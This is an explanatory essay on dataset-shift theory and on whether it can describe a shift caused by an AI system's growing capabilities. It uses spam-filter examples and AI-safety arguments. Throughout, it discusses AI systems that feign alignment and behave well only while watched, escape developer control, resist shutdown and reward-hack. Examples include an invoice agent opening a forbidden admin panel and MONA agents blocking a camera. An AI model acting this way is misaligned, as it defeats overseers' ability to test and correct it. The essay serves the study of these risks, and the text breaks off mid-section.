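# Distribution shift caused by an AI system's own growing capabilities, and whether dataset-shift theory can describe it

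## What dataset-shift theory says and what it assumes

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it receives in use. A hospital may train a diagnostic model on last year's patients and apply it to this year's, or a bank may fit a credit model during a boom and keep using it through a recession. Researchers have names for the kinds of mismatch, methods for correcting some, and theorems that bound how much worse a model can do on the new data than on the old.

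Most work on dataset shift considers data that change for reasons unrelated to the model, as when patients age or the economy changes. Some AI safety researchers fear a shift that the system itself causes. As it becomes more capable, it finds courses of action that it did not have before, and these create situations in which it may fail. The researchers and their critics disagree about whether existing theory can describe such a shift. Much of the disagreement is about the theory's assumption that the new data do not depend on the model.

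### Training, loss and risk

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) introduces its analysis with the example of a spam filter. A company has a large collection of emails from its current users, each labeled spam or not spam. The email is the input, X, and the label is the output, Y. Training is an automated search through a large family of rules for turning inputs into outputs. Each rule is called a hypothesis, and the search ends with the one that does best on the collected emails.

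Which hypothesis is best depends on the loss, a number that grades each guess. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a hypothesis is its average loss over every email that the users might receive, with common kinds of email counting more than rare ones. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the share of mail that the filter gets wrong. Nobody has all the mail, so engineers can't compute the risk exactly. Instead, they minimise the average loss over their sample and rely on the sample being typical.

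A probability distribution makes "typical" exact by assigning every possible pair of email and label its probability of turning up. The training emails come from the source distribution. Suppose the company installs the filter for a new customer, who runs a travel agency and gets plenty of legitimate mail about cheap flights. That customer's mail comes from the target distribution, and a filter with a low risk on the source may have a high risk on the target.

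Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a survey that connects dataset shift to safety problems, write this with one extra variable. An environment variable E picks the distribution: E = eₛ gives the source and E = eₜ the target. A shift has taken place when

P(X, Y | E = eₛ) ≠ P(X, Y | E = eₜ),

where the upright bar means "given". The risk of a hypothesis f is then Rₛ(f) in the source environment and Rₜ(f) in the target environment. Engineers can estimate Rₛ(f) from their labelled emails; the customer cares about Rₜ(f).

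### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The probability of an email X having a label Y can be written as the product of two factors in two ways. The first is P(X) × P(Y | X), which is how common such an email is, times how likely an email like that is to be spam. The second is P(Y) × P(X | Y), which is how common spam is, times how likely a spam email is to look like this one. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers were using different names for the same kind of shift. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, they classified shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same.

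In covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) differs between source and target, but the relation between input and label, P(Y | X), stays the same. Liu and colleagues, who classify this under "individual selection bias", give the example of a classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings, where the images look different but the correct labels are still "chair" and "bike".

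Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call "prior probability shift", is the reverse case. P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same, as when a hospital builds a pneumonia classifier while the disease is rare and uses it when the disease is common. Sick patients look just as they did before, but the classifier can still go wrong because the same X-ray now implies a different chance of disease. Suppose a shadow on the X-ray appears in 90 percent of patients with pneumonia and in 9 percent of those without. If 1 patient in 100 has pneumonia, a patient with a shadow has a 9 percent chance of having the disease, and the best guess is "healthy". If 30 in 100 have it, the chance is 81 percent, and "healthy" is wrong for most patients with a shadow.

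In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. The same inputs arrive in the same proportions, but the right answer has changed. For example, a reader now regards a newsletter they once wanted as spam.

In each definition, one factor stays fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote that shifts in which both factors change are "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Later researchers have tackled such shifts using some labelled data from the target.

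### Importance weighting

Covariate shift has a standard remedy, which the statistician Shimodaira proposed in 2000. Each training example counts in proportion to how much more common it is in the target than in the source. Its weight is the ratio of the two probabilities,

w(x, y) = P(x, y | E = eₜ) / P(x, y | E = eₛ),

and training then minimises the weighted average loss. Under covariate shift the factor P(Y | X) cancels out of the ratio, so the company can estimate the weights from the new customer's mail without knowing which of it is spam.

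Suppose 90 percent of the source mail is in English and 10 percent is in Spanish, while the target mail is half English and half Spanish. The filter gets 1 percent of English mail and 11 percent of Spanish mail wrong, so its source risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02. An English email has a weight of 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and a Spanish one has a weight of 0.5/0.1, which is 5. With these weights, the average error on the source mail is 0.06, which equals the target risk. The company has found the filter's error rate for the new customer using only labels from its old customers.

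Now suppose the target mail is 40% English, 40% Spanish and 20% Portuguese, and the source contains no Portuguese. The weight of a Portuguese email would have a zero in its denominator, but the calculation produces no error because the weights apply only to training emails, none of which is in Portuguese. The estimated target risk is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.048. If the filter gets half of the Portuguese mail wrong, the true target risk is 0.148.

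Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved that the example reflects a general result. The support of a distribution is the set of situations to which it gives more than zero probability. When the support of the source covers that of the target, the weighted risk equals the true target risk for every classifier. When the target has support outside the source, the weighted risk underestimates the true target risk for every classifier, provided that the loss is always positive. Fang and colleagues consider this second case more common in practice.

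Their repair divides the target into a region that the training data cover, where the weights still work, and a region outside it, where the method needs labelled target examples from that region. In one demonstration, the task was to separate red from blue points on a grid of four squares, with training data from only the two squares on the left. The repaired method succeeded with four labelled target points, one in each square. Ordinary weighting worked on one colouring of the grid but failed completely on another.

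Very small probabilities cause a milder form of the same problem. If Portuguese makes up one in 10,000 source emails and one in five target emails, each Portuguese email in the sample has a weight of 2,000, and the estimate depends heavily on the few that happen to be sampled. Ratios with no upper limit are still a research topic. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) studies them and describes importance weighting as a widely adopted strategy.

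### A ceiling on the target error

Ben-David and colleagues asked how bad a given filter can be on the target if nobody corrects it at all. Their answer, for classification with two labels, is an inequality on which much later work in domain adaptation (the study of carrying a model from one distribution to another) builds:

Rₜ(h) ≤ Rₛ(h) + ½d + λ.

It holds for every hypothesis h in the family H that training searches. A finite-sample version adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

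Rₛ(h) is the familiar source error. The letter d stands for a divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are as far as the family H is concerned. Take two hypotheses h and h′ from the family, and find how often they disagree on source mail and how often on target mail. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces:

d = 2 sup |P(h(X) ≠ h′(X) | E = eₛ) − P(h(X) ≠ h′(X) | E = eₜ)|,

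where "sup" means the least upper limit over all pairs in H. If source and target differ only in ways to which no hypothesis in H responds, say in the colour of a logo that every rule ignores, the divergence is zero.

The last term, λ, is the joint error. Search the family for the hypothesis with the smallest sum of source error and target error; λ is that sum:

λ = min [Rₛ(h) + Rₜ(h)], over all h in H.

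A large λ means that no single rule in the family has low error on both distributions. That would happen if the travel agent's honest offers were word for word the same as other people's spam.

Suppose the filter gets 2 percent of source mail wrong. Suppose also that the pair of hypotheses with the largest gap disagree on 4 percent of source mail and 14 percent of target mail, so half the divergence is 0.10. If the best joint hypothesis is wrong on 1 percent of source mail and 2 percent of target mail, λ is 0.03. The bound is then 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.15, so the filter will get at most 15 percent of the new customer's mail wrong.

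The same figures illustrate the proof. The filter is wrong on 2 percent of source mail and the best joint hypothesis on 1 percent, so the two disagree on at most 3 percent of it. Moving to the target can raise their disagreement by at most 10 percentage points, to 13 percent. Wherever the filter is wrong on target mail, either it disagrees with the joint hypothesis or the joint hypothesis is wrong too. The joint hypothesis is wrong on 2 percent of target mail, so the filter is wrong on at most 15 percent. The true figure may be far lower.

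Much of the bound's appeal is that d requires no labels. Mix unlabelled emails from source and target and train a second classifier to tell which is which. If the best classifier of a suitable kind does no better than chance, the divergence is near zero. An accuracy of 55 percent corresponds to a half-divergence of 0.10. Perfect accuracy corresponds to a half-divergence of 1, and then the ceiling is at least 100 percent and rules nothing out. (Finding the very best classifier is usually too hard for a computer, so in practice researchers settle for an approximation.)

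The joint error, λ, is much harder to estimate because it depends on the true target labels, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out, and the company lacks those labels. Researchers typically assume that λ is small, though *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) cautions against ignoring it. A small divergence does not guarantee a small λ, because two sets of emails can look alike and still need opposite labels. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) states that λ is usually intractable to compute and makes the bound loose in many cases. It replaces λ with the average distance between the source and target labelling rules.

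Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, showed that the replacement fails when the supports do not match. Comparing the labelling rules on Portuguese mail requires knowing how the source would label it. The source has no Portuguese mail, so the answer is arbitrary, and the average over the target can take almost any value. Chen and Xia instead compare each target email mainly with its near neighbours in the source. Their bound stays well defined and can be estimated from samples, provided the model's output does not jump between neighbouring inputs and there are labelled examples from both the source and the target.

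### The target that stays put

The Ben-David bound starts with two fixed distributions, then a family of hypotheses H. Together these determine d and λ, because d is the largest gap and λ the smallest sum over the whole family. The hypothesis h is chosen only afterwards, and the bound holds for every h in H. The target distribution is therefore exogenous, meaning that it stays the same whichever model the company installs. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, somebody sets E to eₜ, and f does not appear in P(X, Y | E = eₜ).

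The joint error λ assumes that the target is the same whichever rule is used. To find the best joint hypothesis, one compares every rule in the family on that target. If installing a different filter changed the mail, each rule would have its own target, and a single λ would no longer apply to all of them. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021) lets the target depend on the model and notes that domain adaptation typically assumes it does not.

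The assumption that shift is exogenous is often sound. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of population ageing in medical prediction, since patients get older whatever model the hospital runs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues already recognized exceptions such as spammers and fraudsters, who keep adapting to the classifier in use and can alter the test distribution arbitrarily. But they treated these adversaries as one more cause of dataset shift, and their definitions compare only the training and test distributions, without including the cause. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, June 2026) still describes exogenous change as the typical classical treatment and contrasts such change with endogenous shift, a change in the target that depends on the model itself.

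### Which safety problems the theory has reached

Liu and colleagues set out to match kinds of shift with safety problems definition by definition, so their list gives a fair idea of how closely the two have been connected. It covers security, fairness, trustworthiness and democracy (wider access to AI research). Some of the matches are close. A classifier that learns mostly from one group of people tends to do worse for others, which is both a shift in group proportions and a failure of fairness. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the model will misclassify anything that contains it. Formally, this is a spurious correlation, because the pattern goes with the label in training but not elsewhere.

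Liu and colleagues acknowledge many safety issues but chose to focus on four. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop them, is not one of the four. They didn't set out to cover every issue, so this omission doesn't show whether the mathematics could describe loss of control.

The survey comes closest to describing shift caused by a system's own capabilities under trustworthiness, where it discusses inner alignment, or whether a system really pursues the objective its designers trained it on. In one example, a driving assistant that has met traffic jams only in the daytime links jams with daylight and fails when they occur at night. This is ordinary exogenous shift, because the environment changes from eₛ to eₜ regardless of what the assistant does. The survey also mentions deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to pursue the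 training objective and drops it after deployment. None of the survey's definitions of shift contains a variable for what the system can do.

### Three tests

Two people can disagree about whether a worry "fits" dataset-shift theory and both have a point, because the word covers three separate questions.

One question is whether dataset-shift theory can describe the shift. If a description only has to state that two distributions differ, the theory can describe almost any change once it has happened, by writing P(X, Y | E = eₛ) ≠ P(X, Y | E = eₜ). It is harder if the description must also include what the change depends on.

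Another question is whether the theory can bound the harm. A ceiling of 0.15 on the error rate would be useful, but the Ben-David bound gives a ceiling of 1, which rules nothing out, whenever the family H can perfectly separate source from target.

The third question is whether anyone can measure the terms of the bound before deployment. A theory can do well on the other two counts and fail on this one, as Poudel (2026) found with financial markets in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*. In that paper, markets switch between calm and crisis. The extra risk after deployment is the change in the share of crises, multiplied by the difference between the model's error rates in crisis and in calm. If crises make up 10 percent of the training data and 30 percent of the future, and the model errs 5 percent of the time in calm and 25 percent in crisis, the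 extra risk is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Poudel replaced the difference in error with a Ben-David-type divergence to get a bound for a whole family of models, then tested it on 25 years of global share indices. When calculated with the actual proportion of crises, the penalty tracked the real gap between training and deployment well, with a rank correlation of 0.729. An estimate from the training data alone showed no significant correlation; the data were enough to recognise a crisis but not to forecast when the next one would come.

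## The claim that the dangerous shift comes from the system itself

The crises in Poudel's markets happen regardless of which model an investor uses. Some AI safety researchers fear a shift that comes from the system itself, as it gains new options, meaning courses of action that it can find and carry out in a given situation. The system lacked some of these options during training, so nobody has seen how it behaves when it has them.

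### From safe to dangerous conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. One group of reasons concerns what he calls the distributional leap. Developers train a system by letting it act, grading what it does and adjusting it, but they can't do this with actions that would kill the graders. They therefore have to train it while it is too weak to do serious harm even if it is badly motivated, and the good behaviour it learns then has to hold in dangerous conditions.

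Yudkowsky uses the vocabulary of dataset shift but attributes the shift to the system itself. "Operating at a highly intelligent level is a drastic shift in distribution," he wrote, because it opens up new external options and probably new ways of thinking. Some problems would therefore appear only after the system became more capable. A system can't behave well in order to deceive its developers until it can reason about them, and it can't seriously consider killing and replacing them until it could succeed. If capability rises quickly, he expects many such problems to appear at about the same time.

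The machine-learning researcher David Krueger made a related point in an online forum. Another participant had described misbehaviour after release as ordinary distribution shift, in which the system moves from a situation where it can't escape its developers' control to one where it can. Krueger replied that he was talking about an escape during training. In that case the only changes are that the system gets smarter and, perhaps, that it covertly alters its surroundings. Once it acts on its plan, it faces new situations that it has brought about itself. The developers never decided to deploy anything, so in the notation of Liu and colleagues, nobody has set E to eₜ.

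Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), calls this a self-generated distribution shift and explains what might drive it. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they produce ideas, keep the ones that make sense and build on those. A system that could do the same in every field would keep acquiring concepts and options its designers had not foreseen.

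Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary demigod, Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to leave many descendants. Ev gave them a liking for sweet food and sex, tested them in Africa and found that they did well. Ev returns today and finds ice cream, contraception and video games. When Ev's other species behave unexpectedly, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate, though a burrowing animal occasionally changes its own soil. Humans have changed their own circumstances faster and more wildly than any other species, and their old likings now lead to behaviour that Ev never saw in testing.

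### Safe and dangerous inputs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stated the claim most precisely in a 2025 essay on how to give AI systems safe motivations. He uses "input" to mean a system's whole situation, including the text it receives, its history and what its surroundings let it do. An input is dangerous if successful rogue behaviour is a real option for the system, such as sabotaging research, copying itself out of the laboratory or taking over the world. On a safe input, the system may still misbehave, but it can't cause a catastrophe, so developers can observe and correct its behaviour.

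Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to get safe behaviour on dangerous inputs by training and testing on safe ones. If they fail, they may lose control for good. They have to succeed on the first try with each new set of dangerous inputs, although success on one set is evidence that the method works and gives them a trustworthy system to help with the next.

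An AI system can face dangerous inputs in training and safe ones in deployment. A training environment that lets a system copy itself to an outside server is dangerous, while a released system may be safe if enough people and programs are monitoring it. Safe and dangerous inputs can also look the same. Suppose reviewers can watch only one task in ten, chosen at random. They would block a theft on the tasks they watch, and the same theft would succeed on the others. A classifier given only the tasks could not separate the watched from the unwatched, so the Ben-David divergence between them would be close to zero, although only the unwatched tasks are dangerous. Carlsmith accepts that the move from safe to dangerous inputs is a kind of distributional shift, but he doesn't want to argue about what counts as "on distribution".

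He also points out that as a system becomes more capable, fewer inputs are safe to test unless the developers' controls improve as well. For example, talking at length with a very persuasive system may be dangerous in itself, and a system that is very good at hacking may be dangerous to run on any computer with ordinary security.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 test environments. A weak model can do no lasting damage in any of them. A stronger model can break out of 40, which leaves 60 for safe testing, and a still stronger one can break out of 95, which leaves 5. The environments themselves haven't changed, so whether an input is dangerous depends on the model. As the model becomes more capable, developers have more to find out about it but fewer safe tests to use.

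Carlsmith does not think every such leap has to involve greater capability. A developer might give an unchanged system access to a bank's payment network, which is closer to the usual picture of dataset shift because a person has chosen the new situation. He considers this the easier case and compares it to giving a kind and honest acquaintance the chance to kill you and take your money. The harder case is like giving the acquaintance an intelligence-enhancing drug first. Carlsmith recommends that developers increase a system's capabilities only where it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly before giving it any.

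### The argument in steps

These accounts differ in emphasis, but they support a common argument:

1. A more capable system has more options.
2. Some of these options would be catastrophic if the system took them.
3. Nobody can safely test whether it would take them.
4. Good behaviour without such options is weak evidence of good behaviour with them.
5. Therefore, a guarantee that holds on the tested data does not carry over to dangerous inputs.

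### Premise 1: capability adds options

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), supports this premise with human history. Humans did not evolve to build rockets, but the general intelligence they evolved was enough to reach the Moon. Soares expects some AI system to make a comparable jump, which he calls the "sharp left turn". The system would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, probably without being trained specifically for the tasks it performs most skillfully.

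Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, replied in 2023 that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. Animals learn much during their lives, but almost all of it dies with them, and evolution passes on only slight genetic changes. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Once people could hand on what they had learned, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 survived. Pope attributes the human jump to keeping some of the learning that had previously been lost. AI developers already put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, so they have no comparable loss to prevent.

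Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, which is why he uses Ev instead. But he thinks Pope has explained only how people pass ideas on, when they also have to judge which ideas are good and build on them. An AI that did all of this could go far beyond its training data. Pope allows that capability might rise fast in other ways, for instance if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data.

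This dispute is mostly about how fast systems improve. A system that improves slowly also gains options, so premise 1 holds even if Pope is right. His objection matters more to the claim that many problems will appear together, before developers have had time to study any of them.

### Premise 2: some options are catastrophic

What a system can do depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. Developers can limit its access, monitor it and secure the computers it might attack. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), calls this option control and argues that it can help even when incomplete. If a takeover would be difficult and likely to fail, a system that wants power only mildly may decide against trying.

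Yudkowsky doubts that developers can keep a useful system harmless by limiting its abilities, because abilities are general. A method of driving that works for red cars also works for blue ones, and a system that can solve the problems people care about can also solve problems they would rather it didn't solve. A very weak system would be safe, but it would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one soon afterwards.

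Carlsmith accepts part of this. A system that developers isolate or use only for a few narrow tasks may receive no dangerous inputs, or only a small set of them. The more they want it to do in the world, the less they can rely on such limits. So premise 2 is strong for systems with wide powers to act and weaker for systems with narrow jobs. Carlsmith puts his hope in systems between these two, which are capable enough to help with safety research but still have limited options.

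### Premise 3: nobody can safely test them

Developers could test a system by convincing it that it has a chance to seize power when it has none, much as a fire drill tests how people behave without a real fire. Carlsmith writes that if such fake options always worked, they would go a long way towards solving the whole problem.

A system smarter than its testers may realize that a test scenario is fake. Some scenarios are also much harder to fake than to check. Suppose the testers want a system to believe that it lives in a more technologically advanced future, in which somebody has factored a certain enormous number. The testers can't supply the correct factors because they don't know them, and the system can immediately detect false ones by multiplying them.

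Carlsmith sees two ways to improve the odds, though he doesn't think developers can count on either. Developers can measure, in harmless settings, how well a model detects fake scenarios. Researchers may also learn to change what a model believes about the world by altering its internals, rather than by building a fake environment around it.

Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He expects that training a system to behave well in a toy version of the scenario would produce shallow patches that would fail once the system became much more intelligent. Byrnes adds that even a faithful test covers only the system's knowledge and goals at the time. He points out that he has very little idea what humanity will be like in the far future, even though he has seen plenty of human behaviour and can examine his own mind.

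Poudel's investors also could not measure their risk in advance, but investors survive most crises and can learn from them, whereas developers who completely lost control of an AI system could not collect the data and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares later called the two sides of this divide "Before" and "After".

### Premise 4: good behaviour without the options is weak evidence

People rely on this kind of evidence all the time. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him if given the chance, although Bob has never had one. He thinks AI developers may eventually have better evidence about their systems than he has about Bob, because they can easily run a system through a huge number of situations, change one detail at a time and, to some extent, look inside it. He even thinks it may not be very hard to come to trust a roughly human-level AI more than a human to refuse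 an offer of world domination.

The comparison to friendship is hopeful partly because Bob is not putting on an act. An AI system might be, and more testing does not necessarily help. Suppose a laboratory runs 300 tests and sees no misconduct. A careless system that misbehaves in one test out of 100 would pass all 300 only about 5 percent of the time, so the result is strong evidence against carelessness. But a system that behaves well whenever it might be under test would pass every time, as would an honest one, so adding more tests would not distinguish the two.

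Carlsmith therefore separates deception from other reasons why good behaviour might fail to carry over. He thinks developers would have a much easier task if they could rule out deception. In his example, a system can press a button to get more computing power, which would help with almost any task, and its developers have trained it not to. The system has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To find out whether it would press the button when it meets such a fan, the developers can leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of its training, and then test how it behaves with them. If it never presses the button in these tests, there is no special reason to expect it to do so with Dolphins fans.

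The comparison works because one group of fans is much like another, but an opportunity to take over the world may be unlike anything in the safe tests. Carlsmith is especially worried about cases where the system's capabilities have also grown, because the system may then think in ways nobody could have studied beforehand.

#### Whether capabilities or alignment generalise further

Soares distrusts good behaviour in training for a more general reason. He thinks an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the aims its developers intended. Many tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well, because the same facts and logic underlie all of them. Nothing comparable pushes a system towards any particular goals. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains a system to accept shutdown in video games and to give good answers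 to moral questions. When the system's abilities grow rapidly, it keeps the habits that help it see the world accurately but loses its willingness to be shut down, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), argues the opposite. It is usually easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Small children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the reward model, which scores a system's outputs, is often a small addition to a much larger network. Language models also gain a good understanding of human values from text in which people discuss them. A system that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad and hold back, but it has no such simple fallback when it is unsure how to reach a goal.

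The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Millidge's evidence mostly concerns whether a system can recognise what people value, while Soares asks whether it will keep acting on that knowledge. Soares wrote that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. Millidge grants that a powerful system trained directly against a weaker reward model may find and exploit mistakes in it.

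*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay from the AI company Goodfire, illustrates the asymmetry with two cases. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. If it uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation fails, and the model can trace the mistake and correct it. Now suppose a flaw in the training data has taught a model to be kind but also to want to make people emotionally dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but no failed simulation will show that it is wrong, and whether the model changes it depends on what else the model wants. The asymmetry is plausible, but it concerns what happens to flaws that remain after training, not how large they are or how often they would lead to catastrophe.

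#### What evolution and recent experiments add

Soares's main evidence that goals fail to generalise is again human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet modern people use contraception. Pope's second objection is that this is not an example of a trained system being given new data. Modern people did not grow up in the ancestral environment and then move into the modern one. Each brain learns from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs on different data.

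Byrnes's Ev avoids some of this difficulty because Ev stands for a programmer who fixes a learning method and a set of drives, and the learning continues afterwards. But evolution differs from AI training in other ways. Carlsmith notes that natural selection could not have aimed human motives at genetic fitness, because people had no such concept until recently. Language models learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean early in training, so developers at least have those concepts to aim at. He thinks researchers who learn from cases where AI systems behave badly in new situations should also learn from cases where they behave well.

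*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes one of the good cases. The researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards. In 5 percent of this training, the model had realistic conversations and was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computing power on only the standard material. The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations unlike its training data, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on 3. When the added conversations were only about health, the model also improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including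 tests of deception.

This is evidence that good behaviour can spread well beyond the training data, and it counts against the idea that alignment is always shallow. But every one of those evaluations was safe to run, so they only show good behaviour spreading from one set of safe inputs to another. Extending the result to dangerous inputs requires assuming that good behaviour will carry over to them in the same way. Carlsmith notes that this assumption is weaker when a system knows which situations its developers can test.

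### From the premises to the missing guarantee

Let p be the share of dangerous inputs among all those that a system will meet in use. Let a be its failure rate on the safe inputs and b its failure rate on the dangerous ones. Its target risk is then

Rₜ(f) = (1 − p)a + pb.

Tests on safe inputs can show that a is low, but they do not measure b. Suppose that a is zero and that one input in 1,000 is dangerous. The target risk may be anywhere from 0 to 0.001. Importance weighting would estimate it as 0, just as it missed the errors on the Portuguese mail. An error rate of 0.001 would be excellent in a spam filter, but over a million inputs this system would have 1,000 real opportunities to cause a catastrophe, and it could cause one by taking any of them.

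None of this shows that b is high. Carlsmith points out that the engineers of the Moon landing had no guarantee from an earlier landing either, and they succeeded at the first attempt. Yudkowsky expects failure to be close to certain with current methods, but the five steps alone don't support that conclusion. He also relies on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so many different flaws in a system's motives would all lead it to seek control. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously. Nobody worries that an AI will start worshipping a spaghetti monster when it meets something new, because that would be just one strange failure among countless others, whereas many different flaws could lead an AI to seize power.

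Even so, Carlsmith considers Yudkowsky's standard too strict. A system's motivation to avoid breaking rules or getting caught may be stronger than its motivation to seek power. It also has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters, not on every one imaginable. Image classifiers, for example, can be reliable enough for practical use even on unfamiliar pictures, although they misclassify some altered images that a person would classify correctly.

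Estimating b requires an assumption that connects it to behaviour on safe inputs. Chen and Xia's assumption about neighbouring inputs is one candidate, but their bound also requires labelled examples from the target, which nobody can safely collect if premise 3 is right.

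## What changes when a system becomes more capable

How often a system fails on dangerous inputs depends on which situations arise and what the system can do in them. A small invented example shows the difference.

### An agent that files invoices

A company trains an AI agent to file invoices in a simulated copy of its computer network. Each episode begins with a stack of 20 invoices, and the agent earns one point for every invoice that leaves the stack. Filing one takes three steps. In 5 percent of episodes, the network also contains an old support account that nobody has closed. Through this account, the agent can reach an administrator panel in six clicks, and opening the panel approves the whole stack. The agent must not use the panel, but the reward depends only on how many invoices leave the stack, so opening it earns 20 points.

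The old version of the agent plans three steps ahead. In three steps it can earn one point by filing an invoice and nothing by clicking towards the panel, so it always files the invoice. The new version plans six steps ahead, which is enough to earn two points by filing two invoices or 20 by opening the panel, so it opens the panel whenever the route exists. The network, the invoices and the reward are the same, but the share of episodes with a violation has risen from 0 to 5 percent.

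An experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts only 0.01, so blocking the camera gives a higher total. Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon, which is how many steps of later reward count towards an action during training. The agent was more likely to block the camera when the horizon was longer.

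Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the results Farquhar's team released that ordinary full-horizon training produced the camera-blocking trick at a rate of 91.5 percent. The rate was zero under short-horizon training, in which a perfect overseer scored each step for its later usefulness. The parallel with the old invoice agent is inexact, because that agent can't find the panel at all, whereas a short training horizon removes the incentive to block the camera even for an agent that could work out how.

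### Two ways of counting the same episodes

Suppose the engineers describe each episode only by how it starts, that is, by the stack and the network. Call this X. The loss is 1 if the agent opens the panel at any point in the episode and 0 if it doesn't. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe reinforcement learning in this form, with a distribution over tasks and a loss that averages the outcomes of whatever the model does on each task. X has the same distribution for both versions of the invoice agent, so there is no shift. The engineers have simply replaced one hypothesis, h₃, with another, h₆, and the risks are

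R(h₃) = 0 and R(h₆) = 0.05.

The Ben-David bound adds little here. Source and target are the same, so the divergence d is zero. The joint error λ is also zero, because h₃ never opens the panel. The bound reduces to Rₜ(h₆) ≤ Rₛ(h₆), which means that the new version will do no worse in use than on the training tasks. To estimate Rₛ(h₆), the engineers have to run the new version on those tasks. They don't need many runs, because an agent that commits a violation in 5 percent of episodes has less than a 5 percent chance of completing 59 episodes without one.

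A company can test a new spam filter on its old labelled emails, because the emails stay the same whichever filter is used. But it has to run a new version of an invoice agent to test it, because the old logs only record what happened after the old version's clicks. Where the new version would click something else, the logs don't show what would happen next.

Now suppose the engineers record every screen the agent visits. An agent's policy is the rule it follows to choose an action in each situation, and its visited-state distribution is how often an agent following that policy meets each situation. After six steps, the old version is on the administrator panel with probability 0 and the new version with probability 0.05. The visited-state distribution has shifted, and the new distribution has support outside the old one. The panel's importance weight would be 0.05/0, which is undefined.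 Reweighting the old logs would miss the panel, as it missed the Portuguese emails, and give an estimated violation rate of 0.

A little randomness in the old version would barely help. Suppose it clicks at random on one step in 100, and each screen has ten buttons. Three lucky clicks at the start of an episode would bring the panel within its reach. In an episode with a route, the chance of those three clicks is one in a billion. The panel's weight would then be defined, but it would be about a billion, and the engineers would have to wait about 20 billion episodes to see the panel once.

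Both ways of counting are correct. The difficulty is the unknown risk of h₆ if we count starting conditions, and the missing support if we count visited states. In either case, the engineers don't know what the new version does and can't learn it from the old version's record.

### Four ways for violations to appear

Small variations on the example produce violations for quite different reasons. In the table, "tests" are pre-release runs on fresh copies of the original network. The last column gives the violation rate if the company finds the problem and goes back to the old version.

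| What changes | Version in use | Rate in tests | Rate in use | Rate after going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The IT department shortens the route to three clicks | Old | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| The agent leaves the support account logged in | New | 5% | Rises towards 100% | Near 100% |
| The agent knows a command that works in the search box | New | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| The agent knows the command but holds back while watched | New | 0% | 5% | 0% |

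#### The outside world changes

When the IT department rearranges its menus, the panel may end up three clicks from the first screen. This puts 20 points within the old version's planning range, and it now opens the panel in 5 percent of episodes. This is exogenous shift because the IT department caused it, and the agent is no more capable than before.

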